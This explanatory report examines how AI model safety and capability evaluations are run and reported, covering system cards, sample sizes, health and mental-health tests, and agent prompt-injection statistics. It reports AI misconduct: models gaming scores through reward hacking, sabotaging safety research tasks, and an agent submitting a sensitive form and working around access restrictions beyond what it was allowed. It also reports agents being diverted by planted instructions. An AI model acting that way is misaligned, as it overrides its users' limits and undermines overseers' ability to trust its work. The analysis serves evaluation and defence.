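Developers don't always relay outside findings accurately. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic corrected its account of findings from Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Readers can catch such errors when outside testers publish their own reports.

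Some testers assess models without a developer's invitation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the testing company Gray Swan funds its own public assessments and keeps editorial control over them. It measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers rarely publish comparisons that wide. Gray Swan also works with companies it rates. It tested Astra in collaboration with OpenAI and developed new safety tests with Nvidia, but it still placed Nvidia's models among the worst for reward hacking.

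### Why the configuration matters

A model's results can vary widely with the test setup, including which version is tested. Developers keep changing a model until release and sometimes afterwards. Anthropic says the results in its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card come from the final versions unless it notes otherwise. Apollo's results for Astra do not come from the final version. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they may not match the figures it published at launch. It also corrected Astra's health scores nearly three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

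Safeguards can make an even bigger difference. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 performed far better on cyber tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. This is because Opus 4.8 answers instead when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request.

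Outside evaluators had trouble scoring Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, those who used Anthropic's programming interface got an outright refusal whenever a classifier fired. They could count the refusal as a failure or have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Some tried to measure what Fable 5 itself could do, and others what a customer would get. Both approaches are reasonable, but their scores aren't comparable.

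The standing instructions given to a model also affect how it responds. Anthropic found that the new model sometimes responded worse than its predecessors to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely dealt with the problem by changing the instructions in its own chat app. A business that builds a counselling service on the same model writes its own instructions, so it might not get the benefit of that change.

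Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, affects both cost and score. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the same card that the family's score on FrontierCode Diamond, a hard coding benchmark, rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort. A customer who chooses low effort to save money is therefore unlikely to get the headline result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 5% and 6% at every setting.

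Finally, a score may describe one attempt or several. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The higher figure is appropriate when someone can check all five results and keep one that works, as a programmer often can, and the lower one when the model gets only one chance.

### Three out of ten and six out of ten

AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a later version completed it in 6 of 10. The success rate apparently doubled. But ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck, and a 95% confidence interval shows how much. A common formula for it, the Wilson interval, is

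(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. The table gives the result for AISI's figures and for the same rates in a hypothetical test with 100 attempts.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

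With ten attempts per version, the intervals overlap from 31% to 60%, so both versions could have a true success rate of 45%. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so we can compare the results directly with Fisher's exact test. If the versions were equally capable, chance alone would split their nine total successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Testers would need roughly 42 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

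Three successes are enough to show that Mythos Preview can complete the attack in this simulation, and someone deciding whether to restrict the model may not need to know more than that. But the sample is too small to infer a trend from the figures 3 and 6.

### What reports disclose about the testers

Configuration and sample size are technical details, but readers also need to know who did the testing and under what terms. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers. For each feature they gave 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The averages were:

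| What the report should disclose | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justification for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, including selection and payment of testers | 0.15 |

The reports documented the tests much better than they documented the evaluators. Twelve of the 20 gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Seven described the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access to the model, computing power or time. Three covered conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation chose its evaluators, but these mostly discussed people hired as a human baseline. Four stated whether the report had gone through peer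 review or a similar check.

None of the reports gave what Staufer and colleagues call obsolescence criteria, the changes after which a result no longer applies. Their examples include further training and a new deployment context. Without these criteria, a customer who adds tools to a model or retrains it on company data can't tell which published results still hold.

The survey measured how thoroughly reports disclosed their testing, not the quality of the tests. A report that said there had been no review, and justified this, would have scored 2 for review. The three-point scale is also crude, and the newest report in the survey dates from February 2025. OpenAI's account of Apollo's work on Astra specifies three days of testing and two days of access to the model's reasoning. Staufer and colleagues rarely found that sort of detail. But their interviews suggest that progress may be slow,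 because outside testers get access to proprietary models only if the developer agrees, and testers who are short of time tend to leave out details about themselves.

### An outside reading of one system card

Even if a report discloses everything, its summary may not match its contents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models.

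Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't get. Readers have to take these results on trust, though they may be correct. Simula says that reporting results this way is common in the industry. It also says that Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about contamination but still revealed more about it than OpenAI or Google did.

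Simula also accuses Anthropic of reporting safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its main example is AISI's finding, included in the card, that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The criticism seems fair here, because Anthropic calls Mythos 5's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8 in the card's opening summary and doesn't mention the sevenfold increase. Readers would also need the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

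The criticism is weaker for self-harm, another of Simula's examples, because Anthropic acknowledges those regressions in the summary. The summary is favourable but selective on prompt injection. It highlights the best result yet on an outside benchmark, whereas Simula points to a decline in the ability to block such attacks. Both may be true, since a model can do better on one test and worse on another.

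Simula's last major complaint is about a hidden safeguard. In the original card of 9 June, Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests to help develop advanced language models, and that users would not see this. Anyone who tested the model on such work would have recorded a poor score without knowing that Anthropic had caused it. On 11 June Anthropic revised the card and replaced the hidden safeguard with one that passes these requests to an Opus model. Users of Anthropic's apps now get a notice when that happens. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Simula's analysis.

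## Which everyday uses of chat assistants have documented tests?

Recent cards include named tests for health questions, mental distress, self-harm, emotional reliance on the assistant, use by minors, elections and politics, factual questions, and requests that include a picture. In most of these tests, a model passes if it avoids saying anything its developer's policies prohibit. The health and factual tests also measure the quality of the answer.

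Scores go out of date quickly. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new flagship models in November 2026, so even scores from September are for models that now have successors.

### Health

OpenAI gives health its own chapter in the GPT-6 Astra card. The chapter reports results on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' questions, and on three versions of the general HealthBench. Adjusted for length, Astra's scores were 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, 58.3 on HealthBench and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. A reader who saw only one of these scores could conclude that Astra is almost perfect on health questions or rather bad at them.

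Answer length also matters a lot. On HealthBench, replies from OpenAI's cheaper model GPT-6 Sol averaged 977 characters, compared with 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its unadjusted score was 47.1, down from 55.6. OpenAI adds 2.99 points for every 500 characters by which a reply falls short of 2,000, so GPT-6 Sol gained (2,000 − 977) / 500 × 2.99, or about 6.1 points. Its adjusted score of 53.2 was still 3.8 points below its predecessor's. OpenAI explains that these replies were shorter than the ones it had used to calibrate the adjustment, and that they covered fewer of the details in the rubric. A parent asking about a child's fever might prefer the shorter answer unless it left out when to call a doctor, and the score alone doesn't show which kind of detail was missing.

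But a reply can also be too detailed. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed replies than the company wanted in some harm-reduction conversations, where a drug user might ask how to lower the risks. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic saw a slight drop in harmless responses to single harmful requests, mainly on illegal substances. An answer about mixing drugs could score well on a rubric that rewards useful details but poorly under a policy that discourages excessive detail.

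### How OpenAI added tests for mental distress

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its standard tests did not specifically cover users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, or who were becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Both uses turned out to be risky. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

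In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the aims of recognising distress, calming the conversation and guiding people towards professional care. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the test results. OpenAI wrote a new test for each of the two uses and ran both on the 15 August model and the updated 3 October model. Another language model graded the replies. The table gives the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies, except in the last row, which counts correct answers.

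| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 46% | 44% |

The August model failed nearly three-quarters of the mental health cases, although both of its self-harm scores were above 80%. A test for one kind of distress is therefore a poor substitute for a test of another. OpenAI later tested the older model, so readers can see how large a problem had gone unmeasured at launch.

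Here too OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates aren't typical. That choice also favours the newer model, because a test made from one model's failures will make an equally good model with different weaknesses look better. This probably can't account for a rise from 27% to 93%, but it makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. OpenAI's headline claim that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% probably comes from some other measurement, because failures fell by about 90% and 95% on the two new tests and by less than half on the self-harm tests.

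In a review of the later GPT-5.5 card, thezvi objected that OpenAI's tests in this area check only for policy violations, when the most important question is whether the response helps or harms the user. A model that answered every mention of despair with only a helpline number might well pass these tests.

Later descriptions of the results can blur this distinction. Windows Central quotes OpenAI describing what looks like the same mental health result, 27% before and 92% after, as compliance with its "desired behaviors", which sounds like a higher standard than not breaking the rules. The article's figures for self-harm, 77% and 91%, don't match either row of the addendum, so they probably come from a different test.

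The October update, which was meant to help people in distress, also made the model slightly less reliable for people looking up facts. The model hallucinated on 52% of SimpleQA's roughly 4,000 questions, up from 49%, a difference of about 120 questions.

### What later cards kept

In its addendum for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says it has added both new tests to the baseline evaluations it runs before deployment. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had also changed how the tests work. It used to grade the model's final reply in a fixed conversation. Now a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, and OpenAI grades every reply, so the tests can catch a conversation that goes wrong gradually. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors.

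The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy, so many conversations can contain a violation even when the score is high. If 98% of messages comply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of containing no violation. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would raise that chance.

OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across cards, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing. Readers can tell that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how either compares with the 92.6% from October 2025.

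Another OpenAI test uses conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. OpenAI also runs these prompts with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra improved on all of these sets.

Anthropic's tests include both single messages and conversations. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it uses synthetic messages about suicide and self-harm, which it sorts by risk. Some are clearly dangerous, such as a request for methods from someone in crisis. Others are harmless, such as a question about suicide prevention research. The rest are ambiguous, such as fiction that may be about its author. A recent Claude card has a separate section on disordered eating. In September 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5.5's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

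Anthropic runs the tests in that post without the system prompt, its chat app's standing instructions, to see how the model itself tends to behave. It found that these instructions improved Mythos 5.1's safety results, as they had Fable 5's, so tests without them may make the model look less safe than it is in the Claude app.

### Users under 18

OpenAI tests child safety both for content about children and for children as users. Its October 2025 addendum includes a category for sexual content involving minors, on which the updated model scored 95.9%. The Astra card includes separate tests for users under 18, covering sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. In some of these areas the standards are stricter than for adults. For example, OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers.

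OpenAI built these tests from some of the hardest examples in real use, including adversarial ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, and it improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities. GPT-6 Luna improved in five categories, and its decline on self-harm was not statistically significant.

OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for minors switched on. In practice, the age-specific protections apply to users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18, so a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult may not get them. Let r be the share of minors the system recognises, s the model's score with the protections and u its score without them. The overall rate of safe replies to minors is then

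rs + (1 − r)u

If r is 80%, s is 95% and u is 70% (invented values), the overall rate is 90%, below the 95% that such a test would measure. A school that wanted to use the product would also need to know r, which depends on how well the company predicts age.

Anthropic also reports on child safety. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it saw room for improvement in some areas. It described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on child safety, and Opus 5.5 as comparable to Opus 5. Several small declines in a row could each be described as comparable, so the scores are worth checking as well as the summary.

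### Elections and politics

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced an election integrity test with Opus 5 that uses whole conversations. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, though within the margin of error. Whole conversations suit the subject because someone who wants propaganda can ask for a fair summary of a candidate's record, then request small changes until the text misleads.

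Anthropic separately tests political even-handedness, meaning whether a model treats opposing political views alike, and found Opus 5.5 slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Keeping these results apart makes sense because a model could be fair to both parties and still give a voter the wrong registration deadline.

### Facts and pictures

OpenAI tested Astra's factual accuracy on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, after removing identifying details. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often Astra repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. These conversations are closer to ordinary use than the quiz questions in SimpleQA, but the method depends on users noticing mistakes. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine or tax rule often can't tell that the answer is wrong, so the test may miss some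 of the most damaging errors.

OpenAI also tests the model without a search tool on questions that normally require a web search. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on factual questions and on false premises. A false premise is an untrue assumption in a question, as in "What year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?"

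OpenAI tests image input by combining a picture with text to make a prohibited request and checking whether the response is safe. The October 2025 model scored at least 98.6% in all six categories, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. OpenAI still used the test for Astra, which generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores only cover harmful requests, so they are little help to someone who wants the model to read the dose correctly from a photo of a medicine label.

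### Languages

Google's model cards include a safety score for use in several languages, where lower is better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports that this score fell by 5.45% compared with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The safety score for image input did not change, but the tone of refusals got worse and unjustified refusals rose by 0.25%.

These figures are changes from an earlier model, so they don't show how safe either model is. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind describes the scores as absolute percentage changes in automated tests, without human evaluation or red teaming. If the same convention applies to Gemini 3.6 Flash, its rate of unsafe replies across languages might have fallen from 6% to 0.55%, or from 40% to 34.55%.

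The multilingual row also combines several languages into one figure without naming them. If a model broke the rules in 1% of its replies in each of nine languages and 30% in a tenth, the average would be 3.9%, and speakers of the tenth language couldn't tell from it that their rate was much higher.

Like Google's cards, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card addresses language, with a section on factual honesty in multiple languages. But OpenAI's addendum on sensitive conversations reports scores only for the whole test set, with no separate results by language, age group or sex. A Yoruba speaker can't learn from it whether the large improvement on mental health extends to conversations in Yoruba. This seems a serious gap for that test, because people often express despair or mania through idiom, and a model could miss the signs even if it translates each word correctly.

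### Law, money and homework

Health is the only field of professional advice with its own chapter in the Astra card. The safety headings in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card include suicide, eating disorders, child safety and political bias, but not legal advice, personal finance or tutoring. None of the 13 policy categories in OpenAI's October 2025 addendum is about these three uses either. Developers may still test them under other headings. A set of factual questions could include some about leases or loans, and a capability benchmark may include legal or financial problems.

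A capability score in law, however, does not measure how well a model gives legal advice. An exam normally provides the relevant facts and a clear question. A tenant might write only that her landlord wants her out by Friday, without mentioning where she lives, whether she has a lease or whether a court is involved. A good adviser would ask about these details and warn her about any deadline, but a model could do very well on the exam without doing either.

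The same problem arises with tutoring. In the Astra card's section on teenagers, OpenAI notes that AI can help them learn and build new skills, but all six tests in that section concern harmful content or behaviour. High scores on mathematics benchmarks don't show that a model can teach, because a model that immediately solves every homework problem would get full marks but might teach the pupil nothing.

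HealthBench comes closer to testing advice because it scores open-ended replies, but no patient acts on them. To find out whether people benefit, a developer would have to run an uplift trial, which compares people who have access to the model with people who don't. Anthropic ran one on biological weapons, and a similar trial could test everyday advice with, for example, tenants responding to an eviction notice.

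## What is documented about agents that act on a user's behalf?

A tenant can check a chat assistant's advice before writing to her landlord, but an agent, which uses tools such as a browser to carry out tasks, might send the letter itself. Since 2025, developers have published tests of how agents respond to prompt injection and harmful tasks, and a few tests of whether agents ask before acting. Their reports contain much less about ordinary accidents, such as deleting the wrong file. Most of this evidence comes from the companies that train the models, although other companies build many of the agents people use on top of those models.

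### Why a test of answers doesn't cover a product that acts

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early browser agent, describes three risks of letting a model act for a user. Instructions on a website can divert the model from the user's task, the model can make mistakes that are hard to reverse, and the user can ask it to do something harmful. All three have milder versions in chat, where a person usually has to act on the answer before anything happens.

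Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a live website when it should not have, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, and it left out details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites. A grader who read only Claude's final message might have missed the form submission.

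What an agent can do wrong depends heavily on the product around the model, which a test of the model's answers doesn't include. An agent that can read an employee's email but not send any can't forward a confidential message, however badly the model behaves. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory when it launched its agent in July 2025 because memory gives an attacker more to steal. An approval step lets the user stop a bad action, but only if the model requests approval and the user reads the request.

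*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability.

Tools can also make older tests unreliable. An agent with a browser may find a benchmark's answers online, so a high score might reflect only its skill at searching.

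### An early report on a single product

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that combines a visual browser, a research tool, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. The card starts with the usual tests for a chat model, including prohibited content, jailbreaks and factual questions. It then reports product-specific tests for the same three risks OpenAI had named for Operator. The table compares the agent with the version of Operator based on OpenAI's o3 model, where OpenAI gives figures for both.

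| What OpenAI measured | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | – |
| Ignored planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Resisted theft of data it would have to fetch | 67% | 75% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Refused privacy-invading tasks | 98.5% | – |
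| Refused prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling | 97% | – |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |

The new agent was better than Operator at ignoring planted instructions in the visual browser, but worse at protecting data and at refusing to move money. In the hardest injection test, a third of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI tested the model without the product's monitors and filters, so customers should have been safer than these results suggest, though the figures don't show by how much.

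The table also does not show that the text browser was safer than the visual one. OpenAI generated the text browser's examples synthetically but based the visual browser's examples on scenarios that red teamers had identified, so the visual browser's examples may have been harder.

The confirmation test measures recall, the share of actions needing approval for which the agent asked first. OpenAI considers the recall of 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. Among critical actions, recall was 100% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

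Recall doesn't penalize unnecessary confirmation requests, just as a refusal rate for harmful requests doesn't penalize refusing harmless ones. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, but its user would soon approve requests without reading them. OpenAI doesn't report how often its agent interrupted people unnecessarily, though a shopper would notice this long before a missed confirmation. Confirmation also depends on the user to catch mistakes. If the agent asks about 99.9% of high-stakes messages but the user spots only 80% of the bad ones, about a fifth of the bad messages still go out.

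OpenAI has other controls that don't rely on the model asking. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, "Watch Mode" pauses the agent when the user stops watching. Testing Watch Mode's value would require real users, because its value depends on whether people who keep the tab open notice what the agent is doing. In a post on prompt injections, OpenAI also describes a logged-out mode in its Atlas browser that lets the agent start work without access to the user's accounts.

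Some of the tests in the card are very small. OpenAI's staff checked by hand whether the agent would mistakenly share sensitive data, and it passed all eight tasks. An agent that leaked data in 31% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all eight.

### Accidental deletion

OpenAI gives buying the wrong product as an example of an accident. Its published tests for mistakes cover confirmations and data sharing, but not how often the agent accidentally deletes something. Unlike a wrong purchase, which the user can usually return, a deleted folder may be impossible to recover.

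The confirmation test is only a partial substitute because it depends on the agent identifying an action as consequential. An agent may delete files it classifies as temporary without asking for confirmation. To test for this, a developer could place files the agent should leave alone beside those it needs to change, give it an ordinary task, and use a program to compare the folder before and after. The developer could then report the share of runs in which files were lost and the share in which the user could recover them.

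### Prompt injection by surface

Anthropic's 2026 cards divide prompt injection testing by surface, the kind of environment the agent works in. The main surfaces are coding, web browsing and computer use, where the agent operates a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

The differences can be very large. VentureBeat reports the February results for Claude Opus 4.6 in coding and computer use. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of later results, adds browser figures and compares Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview. The computer-use figures in the table are for models with extended thinking on.

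| Model and surface | Attack success, no added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Mythos Preview, computer use, one attempt | 0.43% | – |
| Mythos Preview, browser | 0.68% | 0% |

A single average for Opus 4.6 would have misled nearly everyone. The coding result was somewhat reassuring for programmers, but a company that wanted the same model to operate its office software had good reason to wait. The single-attempt rate for computer use was later about forty times lower with Mythos Preview.

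Anthropic's published success rates for browser attacks probably don't all count the same thing. Its post on prompt injection defences reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These are shares of individual attacks, from an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The browser figures in the table probably count scenarios in which at least one attack worked, because they all fit whole numbers out of 148 (Mythos Preview's 0.68% is 1 out of 148). The 80.41% for Opus 4.6 therefore does not necessarily mean that it is ten times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5. When an attacker can try repeatedly, as with jailbreaks, a low success rate per attack can produce a high rate per scenario.

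Later results are better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, though with a true success rate of 2.3% per scenario, a test of this size would still show no successful attacks about one time in 20. The Decoder adds that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

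Attack success rates in coding tests vary across models without a steady trend. Digital Applied reports a rate of 0.41% for the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0%. Either the later models were easier to divert or Anthropic had found a better attacker, and the second seems more likely given the progress on other surfaces.

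Resistance to injection is only part of an agent's security. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### One attempt or a hundred

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a benchmark from Gray Swan. A single very strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. Attackers succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and in 63% with 100.

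If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula used earlier for jailbreaks, 1 − (1 − p)^n, would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The real figures are lower, probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. When the chance differs, the formula has to be applied to each scenario before averaging:

success after n attempts = average over scenarios of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n

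where pᵢ is the chance that one attempt works in scenario i. Imagine 100 scenarios, of which 60 give way to 7.8% of attempts and 40 never give way. The average success rate is 4.7% for one attempt, 33% after ten and 60% after 100, which is close to what Gray Swan found. These groups are invented, but they show what an average can hide. A persistent attacker would almost certainly break a product that resembled the 60 and would never break one that resembled the 40, and a customer can't tell from the average which kind they have.

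The right number of attempts depends on who is attacking. A dishonest claimant might send one or two malicious letters to an insurance company's claims-reading agent before the staff became suspicious. Somebody who plants instructions on a popular web page can target every visitor's agent. At Mythos Preview's single-attempt rate of 0.43% for computer use, 10,000 visits by unprotected agents would produce about 43 successes, if that rate held on the page.

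Gray Swan's later test allowed 15 attempts, and The Decoder reports that the success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. That is a large improvement, but a useful report gives results for several numbers of attempts, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that has two levels of safeguards and runs in several products. The section on agent safety takes up 13 of the card's more than 200 pages.

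| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One product | One model, used in several products |
| Prompt injection | Text browser, visual browser and data theft | Coding, computer use, browser and an outside benchmark |
| Harmful tasks | Privacy, finance and decisions based on sensitive data | Malicious coding, malicious computer use and influence campaigns |
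| Asking for confirmation | Tested, with separate results for critical actions | No section of its own |
| Accidental deletion | Not among the tests for mistakes | No section of its own |

The tests for harmful tasks are now more ambitious. Anthropic ran a simulated influence campaign with a version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked its usual safety training, and later ran the same kind of test with Opus 5.5. The Mythos version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with legitimate security work.

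The alignment section contains the closest thing to a test of whether the model asks for confirmation. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An agent that too easily believes its user has approved a payment may not ask the user to confirm it.

Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for not testing confirmations as OpenAI did, because Claude's approval steps vary between products, while OpenAI was documenting one product with one set of rules about when to ask the user for confirmation. Anthropic's card gives separate results for each surface, so it is more informative for somebody choosing a model to build on. OpenAI's card, though over a year old, is more informative for somebody deciding whether to let an agent do their shopping.

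### The 2025 AI Agent Index

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more than most companies that offer agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public documentation for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates, keeping products that could plan and carry out general tasks with little supervision, that the public could use without programming skills, and that had many users or a prominent developer.

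The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, on subjects from price to emergency stops. At least one other researcher checked each entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

Companies that explain their products in detail often publish nothing about how they tested them for safety. Eight of the 45 fields for each agent concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 across all the agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these, or 56%. They found none for 227 of all 1,350 fields, so the other subjects apparently account for only 92 gaps in 1,110 fields, or 8%.

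The agents fall into three groups. The table also shows their autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs each step, to level 5, where the user only watches.

| Group | Agents | Typical autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | Levels 1–3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | Levels 4–5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1–2 in design, often 3–5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

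The groups of agents that operate with the most autonomy have the least safety documentation. This may have more to do with who makes the products than with autonomy, since several of the chat agents come from large AI companies that already publish system cards. Users still have the least information about the agents they supervise least. For example, Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, operates at autonomy levels 4 and 5. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations specific to it, although security researchers had found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in it in 2025.

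Enterprise companies tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, whose Breeze agents automate tasks such as updating customer records, lists its certifications and names the firm that tried to break into the system, but doesn't give the test's method or results. The certifications can reassure a buyer about how HubSpot stores data, but they are little help in judging whether an agent will email the wrong customer.

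Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards with safety evaluations: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the paper counts only ChatGPT agent and the Gemini model, perhaps because it uses a stricter definition. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and only three had documented testing by outsiders. Nine reported capability benchmarks, so companies were more willing to publish capability results than safety results.

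The researchers recorded information about each agent but left out the card for the underlying model, so a product built on Claude could have a blank field even if Anthropic had tested the model thoroughly. That is the right rule for finding out what companies say about their products. Some companies may also test their agents without publishing the results, so the 135 blank fields shouldn't be read as a count of tests that were never done.

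The Index leaves out agents limited to one domain, such as legal analysis or pure coding, so it can't show whether specialised companies do better. The researchers ran no tests of their own. Claude Code was the only agent of the 30 with information in all eight safety fields, which makes it the best documented but not necessarily the safest. The cutoff came before all the 2026 cards, so some of the gaps may have closed.

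### Who should report?

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT agent and runs the product, so it can test both. For many other agents, no single company does both. HubSpot, for example, builds Breeze on OpenAI's models. Its customers then choose the tasks and approval settings but can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't anticipate every use. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators, and they want evaluations to cover the tools in use.

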